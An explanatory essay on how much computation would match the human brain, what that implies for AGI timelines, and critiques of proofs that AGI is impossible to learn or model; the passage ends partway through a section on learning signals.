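# Can neural networks match the human brain's computation, and what would that mean for AGI timelines?

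## What would it mean for a neural network to match the brain?

Researchers have long used the human brain to estimate how much computing power artificial intelligence will need. The brain is a physical system that produces human intelligence with finite resources, on about 20 watts of power, so a computer with comparable resources and the right program should be able to produce it too. If so, an estimate of the brain's computation is evidence about when machines could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do all the cognitive work that people do.

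The argument assumes that computers can in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can. Carlsmith (2020) makes this assumption in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith describes the assumption as widely shared among scientists, though Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and others have disputed it.

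Even if we grant the assumption, three questions remain: how much computation a finished system needs to do what a brain does, how much it takes to learn or otherwise discover that system, and whether any learning process can find it in a reasonable time. An answer to one does not settle the others. The combination of a safe takes seconds to enter but may take years to find, and a program with human abilities could similarly take little computation to run but be very hard to discover.

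A working adult brain shows what resources are enough to run a system with its abilities. It is less clear evidence about the resources needed to learn those abilities. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* notes, in discussing energy use, that it is unclear whether a brain's training is one lifetime of experience or also includes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it.

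### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most attempts to count the brain's computation start from that event. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by Quanta Magazine's figure, 100 trillion connections between them.

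Some synapses have a stronger effect than others. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of a spike as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Much of learning consists of these changes.

Artificial neural networks borrow this idea and little else. An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic: it takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is

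f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A network consists of many such units in layers, each layer feeding the next. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned by adjusting its weights according to whether its predictions were right. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error, so that training can adjust each one slightly to reduce it.

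Biological neurons are far more varied than artificial ones. They carry information in the rate and pattern of their spikes as well as in whether they fire, and slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions respond. A single stretch-sensing neuron in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". How much these differences matter depends on whether the goal is to reproduce what the brain does or how it does it.

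### Operations, and operations per second

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. FLOP measures the total computation in a task, such as training a network, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a brain or chip computes. In a simple network, each weight requires about two FLOP every time the network runs, one to multiply and one to add.

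Training a neural network takes much more computation than running it, because training means running the network over and over and correcting it each time. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself in training. Carlsmith gives figures for ResNet-152, an image classifier. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, and training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. A V100, a graphics chip of that period, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, it could classify a picture in a ten-thousandth of a second, but the training would take more than a day.

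We can have the hardware to run a system while still being far from having the computation and data needed to train it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) treats this as the most important limit on what estimates of the brain's computation imply. The computation needed for training is still related to the computation needed to run the system, because a larger network uses more computation each time it runs, and training runs it an enormous number of times.

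Estimates in this field are so uncertain that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude (a factor of ten thousand), so a factor of two is small by comparison.

FLOP/s also don't measure a computer's memory or how quickly it can move data to its arithmetic units, which sit idle if the data arrives too slowly. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, and warns that the estimates therefore cannot show which actual machines could do a brain's work.

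### Feasible and intractable

It is easy to get confused about whether learning can succeed at all, because "tractable" has two meanings. In everyday speech, a tractable problem is one that people could solve with the time and machines they have, though "feasible" is a clearer word for this. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, a problem is intractable if those resources grow faster than any polynomial, meaning faster than n², n³ or any other fixed power of the size n.

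A problem that takes 2ⁿ steps is intractable in this sense. At n = 20 it needs about a million steps, which a phone can do in an instant. At n = 100 it needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second some 40,000 years. A problem that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable, yet it needs 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000. Intractability describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger without limit, usually in the hardest cases, while feasibility depends on the particular problem, its size and the computers available. A proof that some kind of learning is intractable would be a serious result, but it wouldn't by itself show that nobody can feasibly build a system with human abilities.

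### Counting the bricks of an old bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can learn about computation from the brain. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge across its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, the town can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. The minimum could be far lower, since the town can't learn how efficient a bridge could be by studying one old bridge.

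A sound estimate of the brain's computation gives an amount that is enough to match its abilities, provided the right software exists. It does not give the minimum, and nothing in particular would have led evolution to the most economical design for the tasks people now care about. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, however, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the estimate is a better guide to the minimum than it would otherwise be.

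Popular writers often ask for a third quantity, the computation "equivalent" to the brain. This is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, which has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. Carlsmith finds several things people could mean. They might mean the computation needed to perform the same tasks by any method, or the computation needed to perform them in a brain-like way, which requires deciding how brain-like is enough. They might also mean the computation needed by a system that engineers could find through training. This last meaning matters for forecasting because a very efficient program may exist that no practical training process would reach.

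The most useful standard for AGI is performing the same tasks as the brain. Carlsmith defines a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. Another is reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, about as well as an average reviewer. By this standard, a system matches the brain if it can do such things, regardless of how it works internally or whether it is conscious.

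Copying the brain's workings is a different and in some ways harder project. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Yet by then artificial networks that didn't resemble any particular nervous system could play Go better than any person. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI research is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. The crudeness of artificial neurons is therefore a strong objection to claims to have copied a brain, but a much weaker one to claims to have matched it.

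### Which AGI?

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could work almost anywhere human intelligence is needed, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Later definitions mostly dropped the comparison with the brain and kept the requirement that systems can do a wide range of work. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to compare systems with a broad sample of adults on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and deliberately ignore how a system gets its results.

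Other definitions of AGI set different standards. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a much higher standard, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI", a term common in older forecasts, is defined by its effect, a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Where no source's own definition applies, AGI is best read as a system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

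*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no definition centred on humans can be called general, because human abilities are only a small part of what intelligence could be. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters little for comparisons with the brain, which are about human abilities anyway.

By some accounts, AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality is separate from level of ability, and that early language models were general even though they were not very good (reported in Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither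 gave a definition or a test.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. Some predicted when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others predicted when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. Another difference between the questions is that people asked about occupations first had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more distant.

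Forecasting platforms show a smaller gap. In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that such platforms need criteria they can check, which tends to narrow what is being forecast and make the predicted date earlier.

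Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Estimates of the brain's computation are directly relevant only to when the capability first exists.

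### From a requirement to a date

A forecast based on computation needs a requirement, a supply and a rate at which the gap between them closes. Let R be the training compute that AGI would need with today's methods, and S the largest amount anyone can now supply for one training run. Suppose the supply grows by a factor g each year, while better algorithms divide the requirement by a factor a. Then

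years until the supply is sufficient = log(R ÷ S) ÷ log(g × a)

The product g × a is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a thousand times as much compute as is available today. If the supply quadruples each year and better algorithms halve the requirement each year, effective compute grows eightfold a year and is sufficient in a little over three years. If effective compute only doubles each year, it takes about ten years.

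The growth rate also determines how much an error in the requirement, R, matters. If R is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, the date is uncertain by about four and a half years at eightfold annual growth, and by about thirteen years at twofold annual growth. A very rough estimate for the brain can therefore still be useful when progress is fast, provided it measures the right thing. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. They mainly asked when hardware would equal the brain's running compute, and needed separate arguments for why the software would follow.

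The formula also assumes steady rates, which may not hold. Progress may speed up once AI systems do a large share of AI research, and some newer models include this feedback. The requirement also doesn't have to come from biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model forecast when AI would become so useful for coding that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The model set the effective compute needed for this without estimating the brain's computation, using measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a software task AI systems can complete.

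## Could it be proved that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn?

Even if a computer could run a program with human abilities, people might have no practical way to find that program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that they can prove machine learning has this problem. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that an efficient program for it may exist. But they conclude from their theorem that finding such a program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human but is not.

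If human-like behaviour is too hard to learn, there is little point in forecasting AGI from trends in computing power, because no realistic amount of training compute would be enough.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as the method needs. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

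Situations and behaviours are both strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of a string that describes a situation. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that people might show in situation s. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s| ÷ |B|. Ingenia has room for a program of length K, and must find a program A that fits in this space and satisfies

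Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

when situations come up as often as they do in the human data. In other words, the program must do slightly better than chance. The learning method doesn't have to succeed every time either, only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, provided that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, for example, beating chance by one in a million would be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

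They deliberately make the problem easier than it is in practice. They reason that if it is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have messy data and want a system that does much better than chance. They also allow the program A to be fast, so the difficulty they describe is entirely in learning, not in running the finished system.

Complexity theorists usually show that a problem is hard with a reduction, which is a proof that a fast method for it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The usual benchmark is the class NP, which contains yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of choosing the best salad from a bar with 30 ingredients,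 when two ingredients that are delicious separately may be disgusting together. There are more than a billion possible salads, so imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years, and each extra ingredient doubles the time. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The hard problem in this proof is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit k and a set of examples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit. The task is to tell which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin flip. "Noticeably" means by more than 1 ÷ 2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and n = 10,000, this margin is less than one in 10³⁰.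 *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. The proof uses randomised reductions, so it also has to assume that random numbers don't make NP-hard problems easy.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, with K equal to k. We would run the method, test the resulting program on new examples, repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If a perfect short program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that clearly beats chance. If not, no program short enough can beat chance by a detectable amount. We can therefore tell which case we are in from the best score, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time. A fast method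 for AI-by-Learning would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so if the standard assumptions are right, there is no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that companies' systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, because they are trained in months. If one seems very human, they argue, people haven't tested it critically enough. They also reject the idea of building human cognition one ability at a time. If engineers could tractably build the parts and join them, they could tractably build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

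Van Rooij and Guest repeated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Much of the article is about whether AI systems explain human thinking. Radboud University reports that they compare these systems to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. The comparison may be a good reason not to use a language model as a theory of the mind, but it is not evidence that machines will perform badly, since tide tables work very well.

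The 2024 paper also describes AI systems as wrong in "exponentially many situations". This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because there are 2ⁿ possible situations of length n, so a system that made one mistake in a million would also be wrong in exponentially many of them. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would imply the much stronger claim that no feasible method can keep doing even slightly better than chance as situations become more complex. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that chatbots routinely give sensible answers to questions, since a random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer. Success at any one size can't refute a theorem about what happens as size grows, but it does suggest that the theorem is about something other than human behaviour.

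### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the problem to a change in where the examples come from. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples from human behaviour, but the examples in their proof come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could follow any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. The proof only rules out a learning method that works on all of these distributions, so a method might still work well on human behaviour while failing on others.

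If AI-by-Learning means learning from any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. If it means learning from human behaviour, as the name suggests, nobody has shown that a method for it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet labels, the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

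Van Rooij and colleagues allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable when n is small. This doesn't explain neural networks' success on ImageNet, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits. The brightness task is easy however large the image.

Hirahara's paper also shows how little the hard cases resemble human behaviour. When a perfect program exists in these cases, it only checks whether certain bits of the string contain an odd number of 1s. Finding a rule like this that fits the examples is easy with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, but deciding whether such a rule can be written as a short enough program is hard. Listing which of the n bits to check takes only about n bits, so the problem is hard only when the size limit is tighter than that. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can buy more memory if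 K is too small, and in these cases a small amount would be enough.

A version of the theorem could drop the tight size limit. Hirahara notes that standard assumptions in cryptography imply that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn even if the learned program can be much longer. Guerzhoy gives the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Dropping the limit would make the theorem more robust, but someone would still have to show that human behaviour is like a hash function in the relevant way.

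### Worst cases and structured problems

NP-hardness is about the worst cases of a problem, and the cases people care about may be much easier. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. One condition might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. But if each condition mentions only two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even when the list is very long.

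If a condition requires a or b to be true and we set a to false, then b has to be true. That may force the value of another variable, and so on. We can follow these consequences until they stop or contradict each other. If they contradict, we try the opposite value of a. With three variables in a condition, setting one to false may still leave a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially.

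Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about human behaviour as someone who calls a particular 2-SAT problem intractable because SAT, the more general problem, is NP-complete. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at have regular patterns of edges, surfaces and objects.

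Learning theory often uses worst cases too. In its standard model, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a method has to learn every function in some class from every possible distribution of examples. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe these as two separate worst-case requirements. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, point out that this model only limits how slow learning can be across all distributions, and that error could fall much faster on a particular one.

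For the same reason, the theorem doesn't give a minimum for the real difficulty of building human-like AI, although van Rooij and colleagues say it does. They made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data and setting a low standard, but harder by requiring success on every distribution. Nobody knows whether the resulting task is easier or harder than the real one.

### Why every learner needs a bias

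A learner can take advantage of structure only if it favours some explanations of its data over others. Suppose we want to learn a rule that labels each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits as 0 or 1. After seeing the correct labels for 1,000 of them, we could label the other 24 in about 17 million ways, all consistent with what we have seen. Averaged over all these possibilities, any method gets half of the remaining labels right, which is no better than guessing.

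Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Their main consequence, according to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, is that every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution.

Real learning methods do better than guessing because they have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The convolutional networks that did well on ImageNet apply the same small filters across the whole image, so what they learn about an ear in one corner also helps them recognise an ear in another. This works for photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the bias would be much less useful, even though the images would contain the same information.

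No-free-lunch theorems therefore show that a machine would need a suitable bias to learn human behaviour, not that the behaviour is unlearnable. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A suitable bias would be such an assumption. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find the right bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that we can't.

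### Could the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij has offered only a partial answer to this objection. Guerzhoy cites her 2023 social media post as suggesting that the distribution in the proof is not completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. But this excludes very little, because a program can quickly produce endless nonsense that no human would say. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest don't address it in their restatement from the same year.

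To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows with the size of the input, so the definition would also have to cover situations of unlimited length, including ones too long for any person to take in.

Another approach would be to look for unlearnable functions within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, so a patient person could compute a cryptographic hash by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. People need pen and paper for such calculations, and if the data include their working, the function may become much easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but that has no interesting implications for intelligence. Code probably also exists for the algorithms people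 actually use, and a machine could learn from it. A person who saw only the inputs and outputs of a hash function couldn't learn it either, so a machine that failed to do so would be no less capable than a human.

Nobody has yet proved whether human behaviour is tractable to learn. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and van Rooij and colleagues fairly criticise anyone who says it is. But most forecasts only claim that AGI is likely by some date, and engineers often succeed with methods that come with no guarantee. For example, they trained a network to learn ImageNet without first having to prove that it could. The argument against building human abilities one at a time also depends on the theorem, so it has the same gap.

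### Is intelligence impossible to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible because computers run mathematical models, and nobody can get an adequate model of human intelligence. This argument does not depend on the number of steps a computer must take. In their view, intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems never settle into equilibrium, their parts depend on each other, and their behaviour changes with context. They are also non-ergodic, so their past is a poor guide to their future.

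A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

where E[X] is the average across all cases. Landgrebe and Smith give an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which this fails. Imagine a gamble that multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% per round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players account for the difference.

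Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning's assumption that future data will resemble training data. Training reduces a network's average error on past examples, but we can infer its future error from this only if new examples come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

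The first problem with this argument is that non-ergodic processes can be easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, and we have just worked out how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simple but say real complex systems are different. If so, their argument depends on complexity, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that anything is impossible to model.

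Non-ergodicity is also different from a change in distribution. Imagine a bag of coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. We draw one coin and keep flipping it. The long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, but the average across all the coins is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But anyone who knows what is in the bag can watch a few flips, work out which kind of coin it is and predict the rest fairly well. A learner can handle a process like this by using what it observes to infer which case it is in.

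A lack of guarantees doesn't make success impossible either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are also materialists who think the brain is purely physical, so at least one physical system can do what they say no computer will ever do. They reply that we could never measure the state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles or write down the equations that govern them. This is a good argument against simulating a particular brain particle by particle, but nobody needs to do that to build a machine with the same abilities.

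Landgrebe and Smith think the whole system matters. They point out that even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, can seriously affect how a person thinks. This shows that a brain needs its own parts to work properly, but not that a different kind of system needs the same parts. A petrol car stops if its fuel pump breaks, but an electric car runs without one. Conversation is a harder case for machines, because a good reply depends on another person, who is also a complex system. But people hold conversations without a model of each other's brains, so a partial understanding of the other person must be enough.

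Some people who believe AGI is possible appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as we like, provided the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this doesn't mean training will ever find the right weights. They add that people have no fixed function from inputs to outputs, since their responses depend on a changing context. But a network that takes the recent context as part of its input can respond differently at different times while its function stays the same. Learnability is the more serious concern. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models are about learnability, including some that seem to be about what a network can represent.

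Landgrebe and Smith also argue that some of AI's apparent progress is an illusion, because models have seen the answers to the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is not publicly available. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this gap is due to the newer test's longer and harder tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems from the older test that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions,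 which would have made models look worse than they were.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI is impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on truly new material. New mathematics is a good test, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. Six weeks after the date on their article, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Landgrebe and Smith could still say that mathematics has fixed rules, while conversation and practical skills do not, but that would be a much narrower claim than that machines can't cope with anything new.

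### What human learners show

Children learn to behave like humans in less than two decades, so at least one kind of learner can feasibly do it. This is consistent with the Ingenia theorem, because a child can't learn from every possible distribution either. Evolution has already shaped children's brains for learning human behaviour, which gives them a strong inductive bias. They also learn by acting and seeing the results, whereas Ingenia only collects examples. Children therefore show that a suitable starting point exists, but not how hard it would be for engineers to find one.

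Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to make a stronger argument. If a physical process produced humans, and producing something with human language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP (computers can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time) or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second possibility isn't absurd, because only planets where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it. Guerzhoy still thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP are different.

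But evolution only had to produce human intelligence once. Even an exponential search can succeed if the problem is small enough or the search is large enough, and evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. We can't tell from evolution's success whether engineers could do the same with the computers they have. But engineers can train their systems on an enormous record of what people have said and done, which gives them an advantage over evolution.

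## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

Researchers usually look to the brain to estimate how much computation a program with human abilities would need once it was running, which is a separate question from how hard such a program is to find. Strictly speaking, the brain performs no floating-point operations, because it works with chemicals and voltages rather than stored numbers. Researchers instead estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do the same work.

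Carlsmith gives the most weight to a mechanistic estimate, which counts the brain's signals and asks how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one. Whatever happens inside a brain cell can influence behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. In its simplest form, the calculation is

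FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith estimates the brain's computation by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The low figures give 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high ones give 10¹⁷.

### Counting the spikes

An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain's 10¹¹ neurons (rounding up from 86 billion) have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

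Researchers have disagreed more about the firing rate. Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. These may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex almost never fire. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, though, and some early estimates treated such rates as typical. Kurzweil used 200 spikes per second in 1999, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used about 100 in 1998.

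Researchers can use the brain's energy use to check the average firing rate without recording from every cell. A neuron uses energy to pump ions back out after each spike, and the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that this supply can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron in the human cortex. When he chose assumptions that minimized the energy used per spike, he got 0.94. Carlsmith relies mainly on this result for the range of 0.1 to 1. If the true average were 10, the top of the final range would be ten times higher.

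Multiplying synapses by firing rates gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

### What a spike costs

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from a very simple model, in which the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage whenever a spike arrives. The addition doesn't need to be very precise, because estimates of how much information a synapse's strength can hold range from less than one bit to about five, while a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

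Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds as channels in the membrane open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Synapses are also unreliable, and often release no chemical when a spike arrives. Simulating this randomness probably adds few FLOP, because computers can generate random numbers with little computation. Carlsmith rounds the high figure up to 100 FLOP to leave room for complications like these.

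This calculation assumes that a synapse requires no computation except when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second, compared with at most once in Carlsmith's estimate, so the total would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Updating at every step seems to be more a convenience for programmers than a requirement of the brain's work, since a synapse that is neither receiving a spike nor changing its strength has no effect to calculate. But cells in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and the total would be much higher if the whole brain needed such precision.

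The computer also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to check each neuron every millisecond, so this can take as much computation as the synapses do. The simple units in artificial networks need about one FLOP per check, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons checked 100 times a second. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations for ion currents through the membrane, needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this model more detailed than necessary, and uses it as the upper limit.

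### Learning and other signals

The brain keeps learning while it works, so its compute per second has to include the operations that change its synapses. These are separate from the training compute used to acquire adult abilities.

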